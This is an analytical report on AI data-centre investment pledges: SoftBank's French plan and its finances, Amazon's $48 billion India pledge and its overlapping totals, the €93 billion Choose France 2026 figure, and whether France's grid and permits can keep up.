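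The interest is harder to leave out. SoftBank's financing costs for the six months were ¥790.7 billion (about $5 billion), more than double the year-earlier figure, partly because it wrote off the fees on the bridge loan when it repaid the loan early. That is about equal to SoftBank's whole contribution in the cheapest version of the French illustration.

The rating agency S&P rates SoftBank BB+, one step below investment grade. In July, S&P kept that rating and raised the outlook from negative to stable, according to 东方财富网's *标普将软银集团的评级展望从“负面”调整为“稳定” 维持BB+信用评级* (2026). SoftBank therefore pays more interest on its bonds than a hyperscaler does, and some institutions can't buy them because they are limited to investment-grade debt.

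### The turbine loss

On 10 November SoftBank reported a net loss of ¥1.115 trillion for July to September. Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026) put this at about $7 billion. Analysts had expected a small profit. SoftBank had made a profit in April to June, so its loss for the six months to September was ¥768 billion.

Equipment for generating electricity accounted for $3.73 billion of the quarterly loss, more than half of the total. About two years earlier, SoftBank had begun paying deposits on more than 13 GW of gas turbines, according to Begeek's *Le boom de l'IA piège SoftBank dans un investissement colossal* (2026). It needed only about 9.2 GW, for a $33 billion gas plant that SB Energy is developing. Ordering extra made some sense, since buyers now face a queue for turbines that runs into the early 2030s. Peter Gardett of the firm Noreva told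 Begeek that SB Energy had almost no other way to get turbines quickly. Son was also betting that data-centre developers short of electricity would have to come to SoftBank.

Then the projects' needs changed. Brent Nelson of Ascend Analytics argues that many sites would do better with a modest grid connection and large batteries than with their own gas plant, partly because gas can run short in winter. SoftBank revised its orders and, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026), lost $2.85 billion in non-refundable advances to suppliers and another $880 million changing and settling contracts. In exchange, it may get up to $2.1 billion in rebates on future purchases over ten years, but it has not counted them as an asset because it can't yet estimate their value.

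SoftBank said the loss had nothing to do with the Ohio campus. This fits Begeek's figures if the Ohio plant keeps its 9.2 GW and SoftBank gave up most of the other 4 GW or so. By September SoftBank had paid suppliers $9.48 billion in total, so well over half of that money is in equipment it still expects to use.

Yoshimitsu Goto, SoftBank's chief financial officer, said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment in a young industry and now had to reassess whether it had bought the right things. The French sites are meant to run on grid power, so SoftBank shouldn't need turbines there. But it could make a similar mistake by reserving transformers or switchgear before it has a tenant or a firm grid connection. Project finance offers little protection, because a developer pays the deposits on such equipment before lenders join the project.

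### Its record on earlier pledges

SoftBank has a good record of paying when it has signed a contract to buy shares. It invested $30 billion in OpenAI in 2025, promised another $30 billion in February 2026, and paid that in three equal instalments on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. Some of its purchases turned out badly, and DealStreetAsia's *SoftBank's mammoth Q3 loss raises questions on big AI bets* names the office-rental company WeWork as one that "flamed out". SoftBank showed poor judgement in investing in WeWork, but it did spend the money.

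SoftBank's record on building things is weaker. In 2015 SoftBank and two partners said they would invest about $20 billion in 20 GW of solar power in India. When SoftBank sold the business to Adani Green Energy in 2021, the portfolio was about 5 GW, much of it unfinished. In 2018 Son signed a memorandum with Saudi Arabia for 200 GW of solar power by 2030, at a cost of about $200 billion, but SoftBank never built it. The Indian plan is probably the better guide to France, since SoftBank did build a real business in India, though at about a quarter of the promised size.

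Stargate is more recent and more like the French project. Son announced it at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Larry Ellison of Oracle, according to Japan Today's *SoftBank reports 3rd quarter loss weeks after announcing AI investment with Trump*. Its Abilene site was running chips within a year, which is fast for the industry. However, several companies are behind Stargate, so Abilene is weak evidence of what SoftBank can do as lead developer, its role in France.

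### Whether lenders will follow

Those who think SoftBank can carry its debts point to its assets. In August the broker XTB (2026) argued that SoftBank's net asset value and LTV did not support talk of tension among lenders to AI companies. In November, after the turbine loss, analysts at the bank Macquarie still saw long-term support in SoftBank's "balance-sheet resilience". Neither was assessing the French plan, but their argument helps it indirectly, because project lenders will deal with a sponsor that can meet its own obligations.

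Those who doubt SoftBank can pay mostly point to the number of projects it has taken on. Before its August results, analysts were asking how it would keep funding OpenAI and how its rising debt would affect its balance sheet, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings* (2026). A Bloomberg article republished by Energy Connects, *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026), listed SoftBank's ability to finance its many AI commitments among the unknowns in Macron's plans.

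Conditions have worsened since then. By 11 November SoftBank's shares had fallen by more than half from their June peak. Goto said this was not the time to invest aggressively, citing the fall in stock markets and wider credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay. He was speaking about SoftBank in general, but if the company follows this advice, it will delay its least advanced projects first, and these include the French sites.

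The two sides disagree less than they seem to. SoftBank can probably afford a tenth or even a fifth of the €45 billion, provided that Arm's shares don't collapse, but it can't afford most of that sum while also building in Ohio. Whether it can pay therefore depends on whether a financially strong tenant signs a long lease, because without one lenders will lend less and SoftBank will have to cover the difference.

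Bosquel will be the first test. To open 1 GW there in 2028, SoftBank would probably have to start building in 2027. By then it would need a tenant and loans for most of the roughly €14.5 billion cost. On the most favourable assumptions in the illustration, SoftBank itself would contribute about €1.5 billion, less than half of what it lost on turbines.

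## What has Amazon pledged to spend in India?

Amazon can fund its Indian plans from its own budget, so it depends much less on lenders than SoftBank does. Its $48 billion pledge combines two announcements. On 10 December, at its annual Smbhav summit in New Delhi, Amazon (2025) announced more than $35 billion of investment "across all its businesses" in India through 2030. In June 2026 it added $13 billion, all for AI and cloud infrastructure, which brought its planned spending in that area to over $21 billion. The December plan must therefore have included a little over $8 billion for such infrastructure, though Amazon didn't break the sum down at the time.

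| Part of the $48 billion | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI and cloud, within the December 2025 plan | Just over $8 billion | 17% |
| AI and cloud, added in June 2026 | $13 billion | 27% |
| Everything else | About $27 billion | 56% |

The 44% for AI and cloud is an upper limit on what Amazon will spend on AI data centres in India, because Amazon gave no split between the two and AWS data centres also run banking systems, websites and government databases. Amazon's wording has also changed. In May 2023 AWS announced $12.7 billion for "cloud infrastructure" in India, according to Amazon's *AWS’s long-term commitment in India to reach 1,36,500 crores* (2023). On 4 December, Amazon (2025) described the same $12.7 billion as money for "local cloud and AI infrastructure".

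### What the other $27 billion pays for

The most visible part of the rest is Amazon's delivery network. Amazon planned to open more than 20 fulfilment centres, the warehouses where staff pack orders, and over 100 local delivery stations in India during 2026. These are fairly cheap. In April Amazon (2026) budgeted about $300 million for the year to strengthen its Indian operations network and improve its workers' safety and welfare. In 2025, about $233 million was enough to open 17 fulfilment centres. The remaining $27 billion averages $5.4 billion a year over five years, 18 times the 2026 operations budget.

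Wages and other running costs probably make up much of the difference. Amazon said the December plan would fund its "growing talent pool" along with transport networks, digital payments and technology. Its figure for past investment in India, nearly $40 billion since 2010, also includes employees' pay. Amazon hasn't said that the $48 billion does too, but it adds the two figures to reach a total of $88 billion, which makes sense only if both count the same things.

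The data-centre money may include running costs too. When it opened its Hyderabad data centres, Amazon (2022) said it would invest $4.4 billion there by 2030, counting construction, utility bills, facility costs and purchases from regional businesses as investment. If AWS still counts this way, part of the $21 billion will pay for electricity at data centres that were already running when Amazon made the pledge.

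Amazon's $21 billion seems to include chips, unlike SoftBank's total for France, since Amazon says the money will give Indian customers access to its own AI chips.

### The data centres in Mumbai and Hyderabad

AWS groups its data centres into regions. It opened one in Mumbai in 2016 and another in Hyderabad in November 2022. Each region has several "availability zones" (Hyderabad has three), each with its own power and cooling and far enough from the others that a failure in one should not stop the rest. Amazon will use the new money to expand both regions and supply them with Trainium, its AI chip, and Bedrock, a service through which customers use AI models from several developers.

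In June, Amazon gave no capacity in megawatts and no opening dates, but the projects already compared with SoftBank's allow a rough estimate. At the cost per gigawatt of Nebius's site in Béthune, $21 billion would buy about 550 MW of fully equipped AI capacity, and at the rate of SoftBank's Ohio plan about 420 MW. Amazon might get more for its money because it designs its own chips, or less because it will also spend on ordinary cloud computing and running costs. Either way, the capacity is likely to be closer to that of SoftBank's smallest French site, at Bouchain, than to the 3.1 GW of SoftBank's first phase in France.

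The best-documented project near Mumbai is at Balkum, in the city of Thane. Amazon plans to spend around ₹470 billion (about $5 billion) building on 53 acres there, according to an August news report collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), which tracks complaints against companies. Residents oppose the project. Amazon's figures for its Mumbai region probably include the site, which would then account for nearly a quarter of the $21 billion.

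The Thane plans include nearly 190 diesel generators for backup power. If each supplies 2 to 3 MW, a common size at large data centres, they could supply roughly 400 to 570 MW in total, though some would be spares. This is only a guess at the site's capacity. If it is about right, $5 billion would pay for the buildings and electrical equipment but not the AI chips to fill them, and equipping this one site would take most of Amazon's Indian AI budget.

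The Free Press Journal (2025) reported in December that AWS had an agreement with the Telangana state government to invest $7 billion in Hyderabad over 14 years, to about 2039. If AWS spread the money evenly, it would spend only $2.5 billion there between 2026 and 2030, leaving more than $18 billion of the AI and cloud budget for Mumbai. AWS may well spend faster at first, but the agreement suggests that Mumbai will get most of the new capacity.

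### How the totals overlap

Amazon has announced several totals for India since 2023, and adding them together would count much of the money more than once.

| Announced | Total | Period | Overlap with the other totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $26 billion | Up to 2030 | Includes about $11 billion that Amazon had already spent |
| December 2025 | $35 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Probably includes what remained of the 2023 plan |
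| June 2026 | $48 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Includes the $35 billion |
| June 2026 | $88 billion | 2010 to 2030 | Includes the $48 billion and nearly $40 billion of past spending |

The $26 billion included about $11 billion that Amazon had already invested in India and nearly $15 billion more that it planned to invest by 2030, according to Telangana Today's *Amazon CEO pledges $26 billion investment in India by 2030* (2023). The Jakarta Post (2023) reported that $6.5 billion of the total was new and that Jassy gave no breakdown. AWS had announced its $12.7 billion a month earlier. If that was part of the nearly $15 billion, Amazon had planned only about $2 billion for all its other Indian businesses over more than seven years. It now plans to spend about $27 billion on them over five years.

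A change in counting probably explains more of the rise from $26 billion to $48 billion than any growth in Amazon's ambitions for Indian retail. Amazon's figure for past investment rose from about $11 billion in June 2023 to nearly $40 billion in December 2025. If both figures counted the same things, Amazon would have spent about $29 billion in two and a half years, or nearly $12 billion a year, and the new plan, at $9.6 billion a year, would be a cut. More likely, the later figure includes employees' pay and other costs that the earlier one left out. In that case, the rise to $48 billion would be weak evidence of how much Amazon's plans have grown.

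### How much of the money is new?

The AI and cloud figures are easier to trace, because AWS has published more about them. On 22 January, Amazon (2025) announced $8.3 billion for the Mumbai region by 2030 and described this as part of the $12.7 billion. The remaining $4.4 billion equals the sum AWS had announced for Hyderabad in 2022. AWS expected the Hyderabad plan to support about 48,000 jobs a year at other businesses and the Mumbai plan about 81,300, which together nearly equal the 131,700 it gave for the whole country. AWS seems to have announced a single programme three times, once for each region and once nationally.

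Judging by the June figures, the December plan probably included what was left of this programme. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon to invest $35B in India by 2030* (2025) said it was unclear how the new sum related to AWS's earlier pledges. Six days before announcing the $35 billion, Amazon said it was "on track" to invest the $12.7 billion by 2030. If the $8 billion or so for data centres in the December plan was the unspent part, AWS would have spent about $4.7 billion between 2023 and 2025, or $1.6 billion a year. That is plausible, since AWS had spent $3.7 billion on its Mumbai region over the previous seven years and had since opened a second region.

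On this reading, AWS had first promised $8 billion of the $21 billion in 2023, and the other $13 billion was new in June 2026, so Amazon's description of it as "additional" is fair. AWS's annual spending in India would rise substantially, from about $1.6 billion to $4.2 billion.

The new part could be a little smaller if AWS had fallen behind its 2023 plan, since more of that plan's money would have been left to spend after 2025. If AWS had spent only $3 billion by the end of 2025, for example, $9.7 billion would have remained, and only about $11.3 billion of the $21 billion would be new.

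Amazon had pledged most of the $48 billion at least six months before Jassy met Modi in June. The more recent $13 billion made up 27% of the total.

### India's share of Amazon's spending

Spread evenly over five years, the plan comes to $9.6 billion a year, including $4.2 billion for AI and cloud. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, that Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects worldwide in 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025. The Indian plan's yearly average is 4.4% of the 2026 total, and its AI and cloud portion is 1.9%.

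Both percentages are probably too high. The Indian figures seem to include running costs, while the $220 billion covers only capital spending, including robots, chips and satellites as well as data centres. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's October earnings call, reports that the company also expects capital spending to rise significantly in 2027. India's share will fall unless Amazon spends more there in the later years of the plan.

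Amazon spent $75.9 billion on capital projects between July and September 2026. At that rate, it would spend its five-year, $21 billion AI and cloud budget for India in less than four weeks. In July, it raised its 2026 spending forecast by $20 billion because of higher memory costs, according to Fortune (2026). That one-year increase nearly equals the five-year India budget. Pledging a sum of money rather than a capacity has a weakness, because Amazon can honour the pledge in full and still install fewer chips if prices keep rising.

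Amazon can afford its Indian data centres, even though it is spending more cash than its operations generate. In October Amazon (2026) reported $168.3 billion of operating cash flow over the previous twelve months, but its purchases of property and equipment exceeded this by $42.4 billion. The $4.2 billion a year for Indian data centres is about 2.5% of its operating cash flow. If Amazon has to economise, its Indian sites will compete for chips with sites elsewhere, including Spain, where it plans to spend €33.7 billion. Nothing in the June announcement would stop Amazon from delaying the Indian sites.

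### How Amazon counts jobs and exports

Amazon has promised to support 3.8 million jobs in India in 2030, 1 million more than it counted in 2024. Amazon itself would employ only some of those extra people, because the count includes "direct, indirect, induced and seasonal" jobs. Direct jobs are at Amazon, indirect jobs are at its suppliers and partners, and induced jobs exist because all these workers spend their wages. Economists routinely use these categories, but the number of induced jobs is a model's estimate that nobody can check by counting employees.

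The current estimate comes from Keystone Strategy, a consulting firm that Amazon describes as independent. Keystone has also produced studies of Amazon's economic impact in the United States and Europe, and says it collaborates with Amazon on them. This is a reason to look closely at the estimate's definitions, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

In 2020 Amazon promised 2 million direct and indirect jobs by 2025. It later said it had exceeded this goal, but it had added induced jobs to the count, citing 2.8 million "direct, indirect and induced" jobs. Amazon may have passed 2 million without the induced jobs, but it's impossible to tell from the total.

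Data centres account for few of these jobs. AWS expected its $12.7 billion programme to support 131,700 full-time jobs a year at Indian businesses, in fields such as construction, maintenance and telecommunications. Scaled up to AWS's larger yearly budget, that would be about 350,000 jobs, less than a tenth of the 3.8 million. Far fewer people will work inside the buildings. Amazon said in a reply published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that the water permit for the Thane site allows 10,000 litres a day for drinking water and toilets. That would supply a few hundred people at most.

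Amazon made its export pledge before either investment plan. In December Amazon (2024) set a target of $80 billion in cumulative online exports from India by 2030, a year before it announced the $35 billion. Indian businesses sell these goods to customers abroad through Amazon's Global Selling programme, so most of the money goes to the sellers. The target includes past sales, which had reached about $20 billion over ten years. To meet it, sellers would have to average $12 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, up from $2 billion. Amazon met its previous export goal, but this one requires much faster growth, and extra data centres will do little to help.

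Amazon's other June promises were to bring AI to 15 million small businesses and AI lessons to 4 million pupils in government schools. These also predate the $48 billion plan, as Amazon had already made both on 4 December 2025.

### What Amazon has spent and built so far

Amazon has published only partial figures for its spending on Indian data centres. It spent $3.7 billion on the Mumbai region from 2016 to 2022, including the cost of running it. In July 2026 Amazon said it had invested more than $1.3 billion in the Hyderabad region by the end of 2025. These amounts add up to about $5 billion, but they leave out Mumbai after 2022, for which Amazon has given no separate figure. If the $8 billion in the December plan was left over from 2023, the total by the end of 2025 was closer to $8.4 billion.

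AWS looks somewhat behind schedule in Hyderabad. It planned to invest $4.4 billion there by 2030 and had invested about $1.3 billion, or 30%, after three of the eight years. This may slightly overstate the delay, because the $4.4 billion included running costs and the $1.3 billion may not. Companies also often spend more in the later years of a plan, once they have customers for the new space. But AWS would need to spend at least $600 million a year in Hyderabad to reach the target it set in 2022, excluding anything from the June pledge.

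The clearest progress since June is also in Hyderabad. On 15 July AWS broke ground on a data centre in Bharat Future City, a new urban area that Telangana's government is developing outside Hyderabad. Amazon already ran at least three data centres near the city, according to The News Minute. The chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, said he would hold monthly meetings on Amazon's investments in the state and invited the company to invest ₹1 trillion (a little over $10 billion) there by 2034. Amazon has not accepted that figure, and its account of the ceremony did not include the building's capacity or completion date.

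Amazon described the new data centre as part of its $48 billion pledge. The News Minute linked the centre to an earlier promise of ₹600 billion, then about $7 billion, which AWS made to Telangana at Davos in January 2025. In a statement on that promise, the Government of Telangana quoted AWS vice-president Kerry Person as saying that Hyderabad would support AI "in the near future". The $7 billion agreement of December 2025 probably formalised the same promise, so the building now counts towards several announcements.

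The site also predates the June pledge. Data Center Map's *Amazon AWS HYD* places the campus at Meerkhanpet and describes the work as its second phase. The Hindu reported that Amazon had obtained environmental clearance in 2020 for data centres at Meerkhanpet and at Chandanvelly, also near Hyderabad. AWS would probably have expanded at Meerkhanpet without the extra $13 billion, but the money may let it build faster or install more AI chips there.

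## What was in the €93 billion announced at Choose France 2026?

SoftBank's first phase made up almost half of the €93 billion that the French government announced at Choose France on 1 June 2026. Five other data-centre projects accounted for most of the rest.

### How the government arrives at its total

Macron has held the summit since January 2018 to persuade foreign companies to invest in France. The foreign ministry's *Choose France 2026* (France Diplomatie, 2026) calls it the "essential event" for the country's economic attractiveness. Business France, the state agency that seeks to attract foreign investors, works with companies throughout their projects, and many of them save their announcements for the summit. The total is therefore the sum of what companies chose to announce that day, over periods they chose themselves. The drug maker Sandoz's plan runs to 2034, while DHL's covers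 only 2026 and 2027.

The press kit for the event, Business France's *9th Summit* (2026), describes 71 announcements and more than 15,600 jobs. It doesn't show how the government calculated the €93 billion, but the amounts given for 64 of the announcements add up to €92.9 billion. The other seven companies, including Oracle and Baker Hughes, gave no amount.

They only add up to that figure if money that companies had already announced for France is left out. Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, raised its plan from €20 billion to €30 billion, and the government appears to have counted only the extra €10 billion. It also seems to have counted the €600 million that the Italian steelmaker Marcegaglia added in 2026, but not the €600 million the company announced in 2024. This is a sensible way to avoid counting money twice.

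The government was less careful about uncertain sums, and reached its total by counting every "up to" amount at its maximum. Phoenix Group, from the United Arab Emirates, announced an 18 MW data centre near Lyon costing a little over €100 million, and "up to €4 billion of potential investment" in France. The government must have counted the €4 billion, because the total would be about €89 billion with only the Lyon project. The British energy company Octopus will spend up to €150 million on a heat-pump factory, but only once enough households are installing heat pumps. Macron nonetheless described the whole €93 billion as "confirmés" (confirmed).

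The list includes about €250 million for staging the Esports World Cup in Paris in the summer of 2026, which covers hotels, ceremonies and broadcasting rather than investment in the usual sense. It also seems to give Salesforce's "additional €2 billion" in the wrong currency. Salesforce is raising its plan from $3.5 billion to $5.5 billion, an increase of $2 billion, or about €1.7 billion. Neither item changes the total much, because SoftBank's pledge is so much larger than everything else.

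### Where the money would go

| Sector | € billion | Largest item |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres | 79.5 | SoftBank, 45 |
| AI software, research and data-centre equipment | 3.1 | Salesforce, 2 |
| Energy | 2.8 | EDP, 1.3 |
| Logistics and transport | 2.8 | VGP, 1.5 |
| Steel, packaging and other heavy industry | 1.4 | Marcegaglia and Smurfit Westrock, 0.6 each |
| Health | 1.1 | Boehringer Ingelheim, 0.5 |
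| Food, consumer goods and entertainment | 0.9 | Esports World Cup, 0.25 |
| Space, defence, metals and machinery | 0.7 | USA Rare Earth, 0.2 |
| Finance | 0.6 | Freedom Holding, 0.5 |

AI data centres make up 86% of the total. Without them, the 2026 summit would have raised €13.4 billion, less than the €15 billion announced in 2024, which probably included some data centres too. The record total therefore reflects a boom in one industry and is weak evidence that France has become more attractive to drug makers or food companies.

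The money is also concentrated in Hauts-de-France, where SoftBank, Brookfield and Nebius all plan to build. Their €63 billion is more than two-thirds of the total. The Paris region's investment agency, Choose Paris Region (2026), counted 20 investments in its region worth just over €7 billion, about 30% of the announcements but only 8% of the money.

The data centres would create few jobs for the money invested. SoftBank, Nebius, the MGX consortium and the developers Verne and Ardian expect their four data-centre projects to create about 2,050 permanent jobs for €65.5 billion of investment, or one job for every €32 million. If the jobs in the government's total of 15,600 are all permanent, these projects provide about an eighth of them. By comparison, Amazon's four planned French warehouses would cost a little over €400 million and employ more than 3,000 people, or one job for about every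 €130,000. Business France also lists 350 jobs at the factories SoftBank and Schneider plan in Dunkirk, a figure the two companies had left out of their own announcements.

### The other data-centre projects

| Developer | Counted in the total (€ billion) | Capacity | Location and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | 45 | 3.1 GW, or 5 GW for the whole pledge | Hauts-de-France, by 2031 |
| Brookfield | 10 | 0.7 GW at the new site | Escaudain, alongside an earlier project at Cambrai |
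| Nebius | 8 | 0.24 GW | Béthune, at full capacity in 2027 |
| MGX and partners | 7.5 | Up to 3 GW, including an earlier site | Second site not yet chosen in June |
| Verne and Ardian | 5 | 0.5 GW | Paris region, half of it by 2030 |
| Phoenix Group | 4 | 0.5 GW | 18 MW near Lyon first |

Brookfield will build through Data4, which it bought in 2023. Data4's €5 billion for Escaudain is half of the €10 billion in new money that Brookfield announced. The other €5 billion may be for Cambrai, since Brookfield said its €30 billion was split between Escaudain and Cambrai, or Brookfield may be including equipment that Data4 left out.

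The Emirati investment fund MGX is a partner in Campus AI with the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI developer Mistral AI and the chip designer Nvidia. The partners raised their target to 3 GW, double the earlier figure according to Energy Connects, and allotted about €7.5 billion to a second site. If that site provided all of the extra 1.5 GW or so, it would cost €5 billion per gigawatt, less than even Data4's buildings cost without computers. The €7.5 billion more likely covers only part of the expansion.

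The amounts in the table are not directly comparable, since Nebius's includes computing equipment and SoftBank's does not.

### Why some reports give more than €110 billion

In *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*, an article on the Taiwanese technology site DIGITIMES, Chang (2026) reported a larger sum for AI and data centres alone than the government gave for the whole summit. The difference comes from SoftBank's pledge, which Chang listed at €75 billion, while the government counted only the first phase (Katanich, *'Creating thousands of high-skilled jobs'*, 2026).

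| What the total includes | With SoftBank at €45 billion | With SoftBank at €75 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centres only | €79.5 billion | €109.5 billion |
| Plus AI software, research and data-centre equipment | €82.6 billion | €112.6 billion |
| All 71 announcements | €92.9 billion | €122.9 billion |

Chang's "more than €110 billion" best fits the €112.6 billion in the second row, though Chang may have rounded up the €109.5 billion. Either figure is possible only if the full SoftBank pledge is counted. Chang also wrongly assigned the whole €75 billion to "three northern data centers".

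Chang's figure of about 10 GW can also be reconstructed by adding SoftBank's 5 GW, Campus AI's 3 GW, Escaudain's 0.7 GW, 0.5 GW each from Verne and Phoenix, and Nebius's 0.24 GW, which total 9.94 GW. But this includes roughly 1.5 GW that MGX had announced in 2025. Counting only the first phase of SoftBank's project and only the new part of Campus AI lowers the total to about 6.5 GW, which is the better figure to compare with the €93 billion.

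It is still unclear how much of this capacity the announced money would pay for, especially at Campus AI. The government also does not explain why it excluded SoftBank's later sites as too uncertain but included Phoenix's, which are no further along.

Two other totals are easy to confuse with these. The €109.5 billion in the table is coincidentally close to the €109 billion that Macron announced at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, which covers a different set of pledges. The government also holds a separate Choose France for French companies. Its second edition, on 23 November 2026, presented 273 projects worth €42.5 billion, of which only 81 projects and €14.9 billion were new, according to Xinhua's *France : 14,9 milliards d'euros de nouveaux investissements annoncés* (2026). Xinhua used the smaller total in its headline, while the French broadcaster RTL used the larger one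 in *42,5 milliards d'euros d'investissement, 273 projets, défense du bilan économique d'Emmanuel Macron* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026) reported that data centres were prominent there too, so adding the November and June totals could count some projects twice.

### What became of the €109 billion from 2025

The February 2025 pledges are the closest precedent for SoftBank's pledge, since most of the large ones were also for AI data centres. They included Brookfield's original €20 billion and the first version of the MGX campus. Some of this money may also be counted in the €40.8 billion that the government announced at Choose France three months later.

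Business France reports that 13 companies announced plans for French data centres at those two summits, and that 11 of them had secured at least one site by June 2026. That is reasonable progress after about a year, but securing a site is an early step. The agency's press kit gives two figures for the electricity developers have secured for data centres, 6 GW in one part and 15 GW in another. The larger figure may include projects at an earlier stage, but the agency doesn't explain the difference.

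**MGX** has made the most visible progress. Campus AI was already building its first site, at Fouju, south-east of Paris, when it announced the second. It had also signed, in January 2026, the first agreement under France's accelerated grid-connection procedure. These steps are better evidence of progress than the doubling of its target to 3 GW, which the partners could announce without spending anything.

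**Fluidstack**, a cloud company founded in London, dropped a French pledge about a year after making it. In February 2025 it promised €10 billion for the first phase of an AI data centre that would open in 2026. Macron said the agreement "embodies my ambition", according to the company's announcement on Business Wire. In March 2026 Fluidstack abandoned the project, a 1 GW campus at Bosquel, along with a second one south of Paris that involved Mistral AI. It had won several larger contracts in the United States and shifted its focus there, according to The Energy Mag's *Fluidstack Abandons $11B France AI Data Center Projects, Pivoting to US expansion* (2026).

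Local authorities reopened the Bosquel site to other developers. About ten weeks later, SoftBank and Sesterce announced that they had won it, in a press release republished by StorageNewsletter as *Choose France Summit 2026* (2026). The site's land and access to power were still attractive, but the change of developer moved the opening date from 2026 to 2028. The campus has almost certainly been counted in two national totals, first the €109 billion and then the €93 billion, so adding them together would count Bosquel twice, although at most one data centre will be built there.

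Fluidstack left because it found better business elsewhere, and SoftBank, with its much larger American plans, could do the same. SoftBank had won the same kind of local selection at Bosquel as Fluidstack.

### How many earlier projects have been completed?

Macron said on 1 June that earlier editions of Choose France had brought in €87 billion of foreign investment, "confirmés, délivrés" (confirmed, delivered), and more than 50,000 jobs. Business France lists 231 announcements from 2018 to 2025, totalling €87.7 billion. Macron's figure is therefore the sum of everything companies announced, including €40.8 billion from only a year earlier, which makes it hard to defend the word "delivered".

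| Summit year | Announcements | € billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11 | 2.1 |
| 2019 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 2020 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 2021 | 22 | 3.6 |
| 2022 | 35 | 10.8 |
| 2023 | 28 | 13 |
| 2024 | 56 | 15 |
| 2025 | 53 | 40.8 |
| 2026 | 71 | 93 |

Some of these projects weren't finished. At the 2025 summit, Macron announced that the electronics companies Foxconn, Thales and Radiall were discussing a chip-packaging plant near Bordeaux. They laid its foundation stone on the day he said the earlier investments had been delivered, and they expect production to start at the end of 2029. ProLogium, a Taiwanese battery maker also among the earlier announcements, was still building its Dunkirk factory in October 2026, according to DIGITIMES (2026).

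The government doesn't seem to reduce its totals when plans change. Its 2025 press kit, published by France Diplomatie, gave €46.9 billion for the 178 announcements made from 2018 to 2024. The 2026 figures for those years add up to the same sum and the same number of projects, though it is very unlikely that every company spent exactly what it had promised.

**GlobalFoundries**, an American chipmaker, is the clearest case of an industrial project that stalled. It was to expand chip production in France with the Franco-Italian company STMicroelectronics, under a project called Liberty that was meant to double the country's chip-making capacity by 2028. France's Court of Auditors found that by the end of June 2025 the state had paid €574 million to STMicroelectronics and nothing to GlobalFoundries, which had not begun its share of the work, according to a summary republished in Theatrum Belli's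 *Filière des semi-conducteurs*. A year later, Energy Connects reported that GlobalFoundries' investment had never progressed "despite substantial public subsidies". The state had offered the company those subsidies but had not paid them, at least up to the date of the audit.

Smaller factories have a better record. Vicky Foods, a Spanish baker, had created more than 150 permanent jobs at its plant in Burgundy by June 2026 and was investing another €25 million there. A company that expands a working plant has already shown that it can make money in France, which SoftBank has yet to do with data centres.

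Neither Macron nor Business France said how many projects had been completed or how much money had been spent. Business France's yearly survey of foreign investment does not provide these figures either, because the agency records investment decisions and the jobs that companies announce when a project starts. The consultancy EY has ranked France first in Europe for the number of foreign investment projects seven years in a row, but Britain came first for jobs in 2025.

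Independent assessments are more sceptical. The broadcaster franceinfo reviewed the projects announced since 2018 in *Cela ne fait pas une dynamique industrielle* (2026) and judged that claims about their effect on the economy, particularly on jobs, needed qualifying. Sylvain Bersinger, an economist at the consultancy Asterès, found no steady rise in foreign direct investment into France over about ten years, according to the news site Gomet. Investment varies considerably from year to year, and Bersinger's comparison can't show what would have happened without the summits. But if companies had delivered most of the growing sums they announced, foreign investment should have risen visibly.

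The French government's industrial barometer does track projects to completion, counting a factory as opened only when it starts production and as closed when it stops. Openings and major expansions exceeded closures and major cutbacks by 88 in 2024 but by only 19 in 2025, when Choose France set its previous record. But the barometer covers French as well as foreign companies, and factories announced in 2025 would not have opened yet.

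## Can France supply the power and permits in time?

Over a full year, France has enough electricity for SoftBank's first phase. SoftBank may find it harder to get that power to three sites, and permission to build on them, by 2031. Chang reported that officials and investors warned after the summit that grid limits and slow approvals could delay the newly announced data centres.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Macron promoted France's reliable nuclear power and available land to developers, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, and he has made them much the same offer since. Reactors produce about two-thirds of French electricity, with very low carbon emissions, and France exports more electricity than any other European country. The state has added prepared sites, faster grid connections and, since May 2026, a shorter planning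 procedure.

### How much electricity would the data centres use?

If the first phase ran at 3.1 GW all year, it would use about 27 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity. The full 5 GW would use about 44 TWh. France consumes around 450 TWh a year, and in 2025 it exported around 90 TWh more than it imported. The first phase's 3.1 GW is nearly twice the capacity of Flamanville 3, the 1.63 GW reactor that EDF connected to the grid in December 2024.

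| | Capacity | TWh a year | Share of French consumption | Share of net exports | Equivalent in Flamanville 3 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, first phase | 3.1 GW | 27 | 6% | 30% | 1.9 |
| SoftBank, whole pledge | 5 GW | 44 | 10% | 49% | 3.1 |
| All data centres in Chang's total | About 10 GW | 87 | 19% | 97% | 6.1 |

The reactor column is calculated as if Flamanville 3 ran without stopping. Reactors stop for refuelling and repairs, so the first phase would in practice need more than two of them.

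SoftBank's actual consumption could be lower, because few data centres run at full capacity all year. At 80% of capacity, the first phase would use about 22 TWh a year. Consumption could also be higher if the 3.1 GW covers only the computers, and there is a hint of this in the figures for Bosquel. SoftBank announced 1 GW for the site, but *L'IA s'installe chez les “bouseux”* (Louis, 2026), an opponent's account of the project, gives 1.4 GW. If the extra 0.4 GW is for cooling and other equipment, and the other two sites have the same ratio, the first phase would need about 4.3 GW from the grid, or 38 TWh a year at full capacity.

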